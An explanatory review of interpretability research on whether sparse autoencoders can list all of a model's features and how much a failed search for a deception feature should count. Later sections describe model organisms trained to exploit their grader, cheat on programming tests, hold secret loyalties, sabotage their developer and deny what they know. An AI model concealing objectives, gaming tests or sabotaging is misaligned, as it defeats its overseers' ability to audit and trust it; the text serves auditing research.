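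## Could researchers ever list every feature in a model?

The failed searches for deception are hard to interpret because nobody knows what the dictionaries leave out. If researchers had a complete list of a model's features and found that none stood for deception, they could say that the model has no such feature. Elhage and colleagues made this argument in 2022, and the hope of producing such a list motivated much of the later work on sparse autoencoders.

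### The enumeration argument

Elhage and colleagues wanted a way to be confident that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive or manipulate someone. Behavioural tests can't provide this, because they cover only a limited number of prompts. A claim about every feature would be much stronger. A full list of features could also reveal dangers that nobody had thought to look for, since researchers could go through it without choosing a concept in advance.

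Researchers can't list a model's features by listing its neurons, because with superposition, features don't each have their own neuron. They also can't find one feature, remove its direction from the activations and move on to the next, because each removal damages the features that overlap with it. In toy networks, a penalty on the hidden activations eliminated superposition but increased the loss. The researchers who tested this expected that eliminating superposition in a language model would greatly reduce its performance.

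According to a footnote in the paper, researchers shouldn't expect to find that a model has no deception feature, because a model that represents the world will also represent bad behaviour. A more useful claim would be that none of its deception features take part in certain circuits, which are groups of connected features that carry out a computation. For example, the features might help the model summarise a crime novel but not influence how it reports its own work. To establish this, researchers would need to list all the deception features and trace their effects through the model.

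Either version of the argument needs three things:

1. The model has a definite set of features that accounts for its behaviour.
2. Some method can recover this set.
3. Researchers can tell when their list is complete.

A list with 99% of the features wouldn't be enough, because the one that matters could be in the missing 1%.

### Does a model have a definite set of features?

Elhage and colleagues couldn't find a fully satisfactory definition of a feature. They roughly meant a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would dedicate a neuron to, but they warned against settling on a definition too early.

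The enumeration argument relies on what critics call the strong feature hypothesis, which holds that a model represents all its knowledge as directions and that each direction has a meaning people can understand on its own. Good evidence supports the weaker claim that models represent many things as directions, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of representation.

One objection is that concepts have no natural units. "Dog" could be a single concept or a collection of breeds, and a model may not divide the world as we do. Some features may also have no meaning outside the model's own computation, like a counter that tracks how many times a procedure has run. A complete list could then contain many entries that nobody can label, and a searcher couldn't rule out that some of them contribute to deception.

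A more serious objection is that a system can act on something without representing it explicitly. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this tacit representation. The chess program AlphaZero may choose a move because it has searched through many possible continuations, even if no part of its network represents why the move is better. Similarly, a bacterium behaves as if it were trying to reproduce, although nothing inside it represents that goal. A language model might deceive people through many small habits without having a deception feature. A complete list of its features would then be correct to omit one, even though the model deceives people.

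By studying circuits, researchers might find the combination of features that produces the deception. But the claim in the footnote assumes the deceptive features have already been identified, so it doesn't cover this case.

Supporters of the hypothesis can point to a mathematical result. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most K directions from a set of M. If the directions are distinct enough and the features occur in every combination of K with enough variety, they prove that:

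- no dictionary can reconstruct all the activations with fewer than K active latents;
- any dictionary with fewer than M latents needs at least 2K active latents on some inputs;
- the only dictionary with M latents and at most K active is the original one, apart from the order of its latents.

They compare this to inventing a vocabulary. Someone who often sees a tree beside a pavement could invent one word for the pair, but would then need a clumsy phrase to describe a tree on its own. Separate words for "tree" and "pavement" are more efficient.

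The theorem shows that the set is definite if the assumptions hold, but it doesn't show that they hold for real models. The researchers acknowledge that such a strong conclusion could count as evidence against the assumptions. They also address the objection that some concepts form curves. Ordinary features that tend to be active together can produce a curve, and in their experiments small groups of latents produced curves for dates and colors.

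Researchers also found some evidence that different models share features. They trained dictionaries of 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 11,000 latents in one dictionary had a counterpart in the other with values correlated at 0.7 or higher. These included latents for mechanical bearings and comments in source code. So many matches would be surprising if the latents were arbitrary, but they cover only about 8% of each dictionary.

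### When does sparse coding have a unique solution?

Even if a model has a definite set of features, an autoencoder receives only their sums. Whether it can recover the individual features depends on how many are active at once, how similar their directions are, and how varied the data is.

Suppose we already know the dictionary, and its directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (0.6, 0.8) could come from the third feature alone, with a strength of 1, or from the first two, with strengths of 0.6 and 0.8. If only one feature can be active at a time, it must have come from the third, but if up to two can be active, we can't tell which explanation is right.

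Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, explain the classic condition for avoiding this. If at most s features are active at once, every set of 2s directions must be linearly independent, meaning that no direction in the set is a weighted sum of the others. To see why, suppose that two sparse vectors z and z′ give the same activation from a dictionary D. Then

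D(z − z′) = 0

The difference z − z′ has at most 2s non-zero entries. Since any 2s directions are independent, the difference must be zero, so z and z′ are the same.

With imperfect reconstruction, the directions also need to be well separated. A common requirement is the restricted isometry property:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sufficiently sparse z. A small δ means that any few directions are close to perpendicular.

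When the dictionary is unknown, the data must be varied enough to separate the features. If two features always occur together with equal strength, the activations contain only their sum, and no method can recover the two directions. But if every combination of up to s features occurs, with varying strengths, the independence condition is enough to determine the whole dictionary, apart from the order and scale of its latents.

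### Why ordinary autoencoders lack this guarantee

The design of an ordinary sparse autoencoder doesn't require its directions to be independent. Squires and Ravikumar note that the usual model therefore doesn't guarantee independence, although researchers can check a particular dictionary for it after training.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, identify three obstacles. First, latents usually can't be negative, so a dictionary often needs two opposite directions for one quantity, which violates the usual conditions. Second, nobody knows whether the learned directions are otherwise distinct enough. Third, the encoder is too simple to find the best combination of latents reliably, even with a good dictionary.

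They also prove that, for some dictionaries, any encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different latents on some inputs. Two training runs could therefore learn the same dictionary but activate different latents on the same input. For example, the latent for deception might fire on a phishing email in one run but not in the other.

The researchers tried to remove the obstacles one at a time by allowing negative values, penalizing overlap between directions, and replacing the encoder with one that refines its output in five steps. The table compares pairs of training runs by the average similarity of their matched directions and by overlap, the share of latents active in either run that were active in both.

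| Version | Similarity, artificial data | Overlap, artificial data | Similarity, Pythia-160M | Overlap, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.61 | 11% | 0.81 | 40% |
| Negative values allowed | 0.94 | 49% | 0.87 | 63% |
| Overlap penalty added | 0.93 | 49% | 0.86 | 53% |
| Five-step encoder added | 1.00 | 100% | 0.80 | 38% |

The final version was almost perfectly consistent on artificial data but the least consistent on Pythia-160M, even though it reconstructed that model's activations best. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training does not reach the best solution.

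### What a dictionary that is too small can recover

These guarantees assume a dictionary large enough for every feature, which is far beyond what anyone has trained. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, about smaller dictionaries. With the right sparsity and suitably varied data, a well-trained dictionary of m latents recovers every feature i for which

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

Here pᵢ is the share of inputs on which the feature is active, T(m) is the sum of these shares over all features except the m most common, and C is a constant. Larger dictionaries therefore recover more features, starting with the most common.

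The guarantee is weak for rare features. If the ith most common feature is active on a share of inputs proportional to 1/i², the number of features guaranteed to be recovered grows with the square root of the dictionary size m, so a dictionary 100 times as large is guaranteed to recover only about ten times as many. Under Zipf's law, where the share is proportional to 1/i, the theorem guarantees almost nothing until the dictionary is nearly as large as the full set of features. Dictionaries recovered many more features than this in the researchers' simulations, but concluding that a feature is absent requires a guarantee that covers rare features too.

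The researchers tested the theory on the two embedding models, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a close match at all five larger sizes. When they trained dictionaries on different collections of text, 26–59% of the directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the main directions of variation.

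Some broad concepts that had split also returned in larger dictionaries. In the dictionary with 512 latents, the best latent for words beginning with "a" fired on 96% of the examples beginning with "ab". The share fell to 24% with 2,048 latents, then rose to 95% with 131,072. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active latents as the largest, so the concept may have split because too few latents were active.

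These results suggest that larger dictionaries can recover both broad and narrow concepts. But the researchers haven't yet tested the theory on the internal layers of a language model that writes text, which is where people look for deception.

### Do separate training runs find the same latents?

If an autoencoder recovered a model's full set of features, retraining it from different random initial weights should produce the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random seed that sets those weights. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same latent in the other run, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In a dictionary of about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared.

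Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting how many animals appear in both. If the two dictionaries were random samples of the model's features, the same method would give

131,000 / 0.30 ≈ 437,000 features

The estimate of 437,000 could be far too low because it treats a dictionary as a random sample, whereas some latents reappear in almost every run and others in almost none. In a smaller experiment on Pythia-160M, two runs shared 42% of their 32,768 latents. If every latent had an independent 42% chance of reappearing, only 0.58⁸, or about 1%, would not appear in any of eight further runs. In fact, about 35% did not, so combining a few runs wouldn't produce a complete list either.

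Some of the unshared latents were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activations well. A researcher who looked only at a different run could have missed it. Dictionaries overlapped less when they were larger or had more active latents, and more when they were trained longer. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations, not a complete list of what the model uses.

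Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more agreement between runs in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents on GPT-2, and on average a latent had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. Most latents reappeared either almost every time or almost never. Those that almost never reappeared fired less often, and their labels more often described fragments of words or punctuation. Removing them did little damage to the reconstruction or to the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable latents.

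A latent can also fail to reappear because another run describes the same part of the activation differently. Suppose one run learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns

(⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔)

Both sets cover the same three-dimensional space, but no direction in one has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other. At a threshold of 0.7, no latents would count as shared. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2, where the unstable latents differed between runs but together occupied similar regions of activation space. A search for a single latent might therefore succeed in one run and fail in another, while a search for a group could succeed in both.

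Their results are reassuring about a dictionary's overall quality but less so about rare dangers, since rare features barely affect these averages.

### Consistency as a training goal

Song and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should prioritize consistency between runs, and that TopK autoencoders can achieve it under suitable conditions. Later work supports the view that runs disagree partly because of the methods used.

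More training data helps researchers get a more consistent list of features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compares BatchTopK dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with one trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2% of latents closely matched that dictionary's after training on 5 million tokens, but 29% did after 50 million. For a ReLU dictionary, the share rose from 28% to 47%. The paper also proves that agreement approaches a perfect match as data increases, if the best dictionary is unique and training finds it. Without those conditions, more data might not be enough to reach a perfect match.

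*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) instead changed the method, introducing a system called ConSDL. It replaces the encoder with FISTA, the slower algorithm that Barin-Pacela and colleagues used, then readjusts the strengths of the active latents without the sparsity penalty. It also discourages latents that are active together from pointing in similar directions. FISTA alone had struggled with large dictionaries, but ConSDL recovered the true features almost perfectly in all 16 artificial tests. In the tests where all features were equally common, TopK's average similarity to the true directions fell from 0.98 with 3,072 features to 0.18 with 12,288.

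The average similarity between ConSDL runs was 0.84 on activations from two language models and two vision models. This was 18% higher than the average for six other designs, but only 2% higher than the best of them. The gain over the best alternative was larger for the latents' values, whose correlation between runs was 13% higher. The models were all small, and the method takes more computation than an ordinary autoencoder.

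Choi and colleagues found that more consistent methods also recovered more of the true features in artificial data, but they caution that consistency alone doesn't show that a dictionary is correct. Several runs can produce the same wrong result. This might happen when L0 is so low that the best solution is a dictionary of mixed features. Dictionaries can also be similar because their training runs shared a starting point. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in the original Gemma Scope collection had started from the same random seed, so similarities between those dictionaries may partly reflect that choice.

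### How would anyone know that the list is complete?

A low reconstruction error can't show that a list is complete, because a dictionary can reconstruct activations well with the wrong directions. It would be better evidence if larger dictionaries stopped revealing new features, but the stitching experiments suggest that researchers are not yet close to that point. Agreement between training runs would also help, but current dictionaries still differ substantially from run to run.

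Even a dictionary that passed all these tests would cover only features that are active on the kinds of text used to train and check it. Suppose a feature is active only on a particular phrase, and that phrase never appears in the text. The feature would contribute nothing to the activations, so every run would miss it, however large the dictionary. The list would be incomplete even if the reconstruction were perfect and the runs agreed completely.

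## How much should a failed search lower the belief that a model has the concept?

Researchers can't yet list every feature in a model, so a failed search can't prove that a concept is absent. It can still make absence more likely, and how much more depends mainly on the miss rate, which is how often a search fails to find a concept that the model has.

### The odds calculation

The calculation is simplest with odds, which are the probability that the model has the concept divided by the probability that it doesn't. Bayes' rule then gives

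odds after = odds before × P(nothing found | concept present) / P(nothing found | concept absent)

If a search never accepts a wrong latent, its failure multiplies the odds that the model has the concept by the miss rate, which is the probability that the search fails when the model does have the concept. Suppose someone is 90% sure that a model has a concept, which is odds of 9 to 1. With a miss rate of 40%, the odds fall to 9 × 0.4 = 3.6, or a probability of about 78%. The London borough search has this miss rate if Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature for every borough. With a miss rate of 5%, the odds fall to 0.45, or a probability of about 31%.

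| Belief before the search | After, miss rate 40% | After, miss rate 5% | After, miss rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 29% | 5% | 1% |
| 90% | 78% | 31% | 8% |
| 99% | 98% | 83% | 50% |

The bottom row may be right for the general concept of deception. Elhage and colleagues expected any model that represents the world to represent bad behaviour too, and someone who agrees would change their mind only if an extremely reliable search failed. A narrower claim, such as that the model was thinking about a grader during one particular task, can reasonably start with a much lower probability.

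The starting belief also depends on what "having the concept" means. If a linear probe has already shown that the information is readable, the calculation concerns only whether the model stores the concept as a feature.

Real searches do accept wrong latents. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out that testing thousands of latents produces many apparent correlations by chance. Suppose a search misses the right latent 40% of the time and, independently, accepts a wrong one 20% of the time. It finds nothing in 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% of cases when the concept is present and in 80% of cases when it is absent. The ratio is 0.4, the same as it would be without false matches. A researcher who counted false matches only when the concept is present would use 0.32 instead and overstate the evidence against the concept.

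### Why repeated searches add less than expected

Multiplying the miss rates of several searches gives the chance that they all miss only if the searches fail independently. For three searches with a 40% miss rate each, the product is 6.4%. But searches of the same dictionary don't fail independently, because they all fail if it has no latent for the concept.

Let d be the probability that the dictionary lacks a usable latent for a concept the model has, and s the probability that a search misses a latent that is there. The miss rate after n searches is

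d + (1 − d)sⁿ

If a dictionary has a 25% chance of lacking a latent for a concept the model has (d = 0.25), and a search has a 20% chance of missing a latent that is there (s = 0.2), one search has a miss rate of 40% and three have a combined rate of about 26%. Three failed searches then lower a 90% belief that the model has the concept to 70%, not to the 37% that multiplying the single-search rates would give. More searches can't bring the combined miss rate below 25%. This calculation overstates the evidence if the searches miss the latent for the same reason, as they may when they all use the same example texts.

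Training another dictionary can fill some gaps, but separate dictionaries aren't independent. They may be trained on the same layer and text, and share a design that suits some concepts badly. For concepts that fill a curve, Bhalla and colleagues note that different training runs can cover the same curve with different, equally valid sets of latents. A search for a single latent could then fail in every dictionary.

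### Measuring the miss rate with positive controls

A positive control is a concept the model is known to have. Searching for many positive controls with the same method used for the target gives an estimate of the miss rate, which is how often the search fails to find a concept the model has.

The control concepts have to resemble the target concept. The miss rate for boroughs is a poor guide to the miss rate for deception, because a borough's name can be put directly in a prompt and a rater can easily tell whether a latent's description identifies the borough. Deception is harder to recognise but much more common in text, so its miss rate could be higher or lower than 40%.

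Better controls for deception would be other things a speaker does to a listener, such as flattering, teasing or changing the subject. They should be about as abstract as the target and about as common in the dictionary's training text. If the target is something the model does, the controls should be too, because a latent that activates on text about flattery may not activate when the model flatters someone.

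A fair test could work as follows:

1. Choose the controls and confirm, without using the dictionary, that the model has each one.
2. Fix the search method, the example texts and the standard for accepting a latent.
3. Mix the target in with the controls, so the people judging the latents don't know which concept matters.
4. Count how many controls the search misses, and check the accepted latents on new texts.

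The choice of controls can bias the measured miss rate. If researchers keep only controls that a linear probe detects easily, they may select concepts that dictionaries also find easily, and the measured rate will be too low. Choosing controls by what the model can do is safer, but a model might flatter people without having a single feature for flattery. The search would then correctly find no latent, and the test would wrongly count a miss.

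The number of controls limits how low a miss rate researchers can establish. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding all n controls is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, which is roughly

p ≈ 3/n

If a search finds all of 60 controls, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate at about 5%. A single miss raises that limit to about 8%. Finding six out of six controls is compatible with a miss rate of up to 39%. Establishing a rate below 1% takes about 300 controls without a miss.

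The rule assumes that the controls are independent and that the target is like a random draw from the same group. Sixty closely related controls, such as sixty forms of politeness, would provide much less evidence than the rule implies.

### Models with planted secrets

For safety, the most relevant positive control is a model known to be hiding something. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) treats validation as a separate step in research on model internals and lists such purpose-built models, called model organisms, as one way to do it.

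In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal that objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it. The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour and searches of the training data, so the result doesn't show how often a dictionary search would succeed on its own.

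Human teams can't repeat an investigation once they know the answer, so Anthropic later gave the task to AI agents. According to *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools solved it in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to success. Because a single agent usually failed, its failure would have been weak evidence that the model had no hidden objective.

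*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, and trained it not to confess. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation succeeded if one of the agent's ten final guesses was correct.

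With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The dictionary tool listed latents active on 50 general prompts, after another model had filtered out incoherent ones. This tool gave little benefit on any type of model. The best tool, which used another model to generate varied texts for the target to continue, reached 58%.

The dictionary clearly helped in one case, which is not visible in the averages. With a model trained to oppose AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 attempts without the dictionary and eight of 16 with it. Latents for AI governance and criticism of governments prompted it to ask about AI policy. In another case, the investigation failed even though the dictionary provided useful evidence. The model cheated on programming tests, and the dictionary showed relevant latents for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the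 agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

The agent's success also depended on how the researchers had made the models. Averaged over all tools, it succeeded in 51% of attempts on the easiest type of model and 22% on the hardest. A miss rate measured on one type can therefore be badly wrong for another. A model that developed a secret objective without anyone planting it might be even harder.

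Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that training aimed only at planting a behaviour can damage a model's general abilities, which can change how well interpretability tools work. A tool tested on a damaged control can therefore look worse than it is. When Wang and colleagues retrained 80 models more gently, the logit lens, which translates internal activations into likely next words, tended to become better at revealing the planted rule in the models whose general abilities improved most.

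Narrow training can also make a tool look more effective than it is. The controls in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) were models that used a secret, such as a particular word or the user's gender, but denied knowing it. In an early version, training had left such strong traces of the secret word that methods for reading activations worked unrealistically well. Adding ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data corrected this.

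The researchers gave another model the labels of active latents, or the words closest to the latents' directions, and asked it to guess the secret. On ordinary prompts, this information helped in most settings. As a negative control, they extracted the same information from the original models, which hadn't learned the secrets. That information didn't help, except where the original model could already partly decode the secret instruction.

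The methods worked less well when someone asked for the secret directly, because the model could refuse without using it. If the secret isn't active, even a perfect dictionary won't show it.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The researchers conclude that their audit would probably catch a current Claude model that was overtly trying to sabotage the company. But with only three saboteurs tested, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is 63%, and these models weren't trained to conceal what they were doing.

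These results measure whole investigations, and auditors looking for a hidden objective are usually searching for what Peng and colleagues call an unknown concept. The auditors' success rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often a search misses a concept someone has already named. Measuring that miss rate requires separate controls.

### How crosscoders produced false absences

In one well-documented case, a dictionary made concepts look absent from a model that had them. The dictionary was a crosscoder, which is trained on two models at once. Each latent has a single value but two directions, one for each model. Researchers used crosscoders to compare a base model with its chat version and found latents whose base-model direction had almost zero length. They suggested that chat training had introduced the concepts these latents represented.

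Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many of these concepts were in the base model too. They trained a crosscoder on the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, and 3,176 latents appeared to belong only to the chat model. Most failed a closer test. The cause was the sparsity penalty, which for each latent is proportional to

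f(‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖)

where f is the latent's value and the other terms are the lengths of its two directions.

The penalty can make a concept look absent when it is present in two ways, the first of which the researchers call complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model. With a squared-error loss and a penalty weight of 0.4, the best contribution to each reconstruction is the true strength minus 0.2. This is 0.8 for the chat model but would be negative for the base model, so the base direction shrinks to zero. The concept is still in the base model's activations, but it becomes part of the reconstruction error.

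The second is latent decoupling. Suppose both models have the concept with the same strength. The crosscoder can represent it with one shared latent or with two latents, one for each model. If every direction has length one and every active latent has a value of 1, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2 either way. The loss therefore doesn't favor the shared latent, even though using two latents makes the concept look unique to each model. The researchers found pairs of latents, one for each model, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

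To detect both problems, they took each latent that seemed to belong only to the chat model and checked how well its chat direction could explain the base model's activations h_base. They found the multiplier β that minimises

Σ ‖β f d_chat − h_base‖²

then did the same for the chat model and divided the first multiplier by the second. A ratio near zero means that the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near one means that both models have it about equally. In the shrinkage example, the ratio is 0.15.

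Repeating the calculation on the reconstruction errors and the reconstructions shows what went wrong. In the example, the error contains 0.15 of the concept for the base model and 0.2 for the chat model, a ratio of 0.75. The researchers accepted a latent as specific to the chat model only if this ratio was below 0.2 and the ratio for the reconstructions was below 0.5. They also ran the test on latents that both models clearly shared, as positive controls. Many of the latents that were supposedly specific to the chat model had reconstruction ratios similar to those of the shared latents.

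The fix was to train the crosscoder with BatchTopK instead of the L1 penalty. BatchTopK puts no direct pressure on a direction to shrink, and it limits how many latents can be active, so using two for one concept leaves fewer for others. With this change, most latents that appeared unique to the chat model passed the test. They included latents for several refusal triggers, false statements by the user, and questions about the model's own feelings.

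A causal test supported this. The researchers added chat latents to the base model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. With BatchTopK, the half of the selected latents that looked most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap in predictions over the first nine tokens tested, compared with 6% for the other half. With the L1 crosscoder, latents that looked more chat-specific did no better than the rest, but ranking the latents by the new test identified the important ones.

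The fix is incomplete. The experiments covered the middle layers of small models, and the reconstruction error still contained much of what distinguished the chat model. The method also can't separate a new concept from an old one that the chat model uses in new situations.

Later designs face a trade-off between missing real differences and reporting false ones. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) tested a new design on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model. The new design found more of these 102 than earlier designs did, but it also produced more false positives, including shared concepts wrongly assigned to one model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports finding latents that influenced the trained behaviour in all ten of its fine-tuned models, while two BatchTopK versions did so in only four. In its negative control, where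 there was no real difference to find, the method identified no latents as belonging to only one model.

### What to claim and what to report

A failed search can support several claims, and the broader ones need much more evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| This search found no latent for the concept | A description of the search and the standard for accepting a latent |
| Known latents for the concept stayed silent on these texts | Proof that they fire on similar texts when the concept is present |
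| The dictionary has no usable latent for the concept | Several search methods, varied examples, and controls for which the dictionary does have latents |
| The model probably doesn't store the concept as a feature at this layer | A low miss rate on matched controls, ideally in dictionaries enriched with relevant text |
| The model probably lacks the concept | Similar results across layers, plus failed linear and nonlinear probes and behavioural tests |

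*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a failed search may only mean that the layer, dictionary size, sparsity penalty or dataset was wrong. To let readers judge this, a report of a failed search should state:

- **Dictionary:** its design, total size and L0, and how many latents were alive on how large a sample.
- **Training text:** what kind and how much, and whether it included the setting in which the concept should appear.
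- **Location:** which layers and tokens the search covered.
- **Search method:** the example texts, the way of ranking latents, how many latents somebody examined, and the standard for accepting one.
- **Controls:** how the researchers chose them, how many the search found, and how often it accepted a latent for a concept the model lacked.
- **Probe result:** the score of a linear probe on the same layer, including on kinds of example left out of its training.

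Templeton and colleagues reported most of the details about their dictionaries, including the share of dead latents and the sample they used to identify them. Reports of searches for deception have usually included less detail, and the most important omission is the number of matched controls.

Suppose a search for concealment finds nothing, but the same search finds 52 of 60 matched controls. The estimated miss rate is 13%, with a 95% upper limit of about 23%. Someone who was 90% sure that the model stores concealment as a feature should now be about 55% sure, or 67% if they use the upper limit. Readers can't calculate these figures if a paper reports only that it found no concealment latent.

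### Are the narrower claims useful?

The case for publishing failed searches is that even inconclusive evidence can affect a decision. If a search with a measured miss rate of 5% finds nothing, auditors can reasonably spend more of their time on other risks. If the search misses half of its controls, they know to improve the dictionary before drawing any conclusion. Other methods can also strengthen a limited claim, provided they don't fail for the same reasons as the search. In Anthropic's test with overt saboteurs, a total of only five planted and harmless models gave the developers some basis for trusting a clean result.

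The argument against lowering the belief after a failed search is that readers tend to forget the search's limits. "No deception latent fired in this test" can easily become "the model wasn't being deceptive" in a summary. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. A precise miss rate could make this worse if it was measured on concepts that are easier to find than the target. Nobody has a representative sample of models that became deceptive without deliberate training, so we don't know how well any set of controls matches the most worrying cases.

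Developers also have an incentive to choose easy controls or a lenient test. Publishing the controls and the standard for accepting a latent before the search begins would help, as would having an outside group choose the controls. Controls that resemble real deception would still be hard to find.
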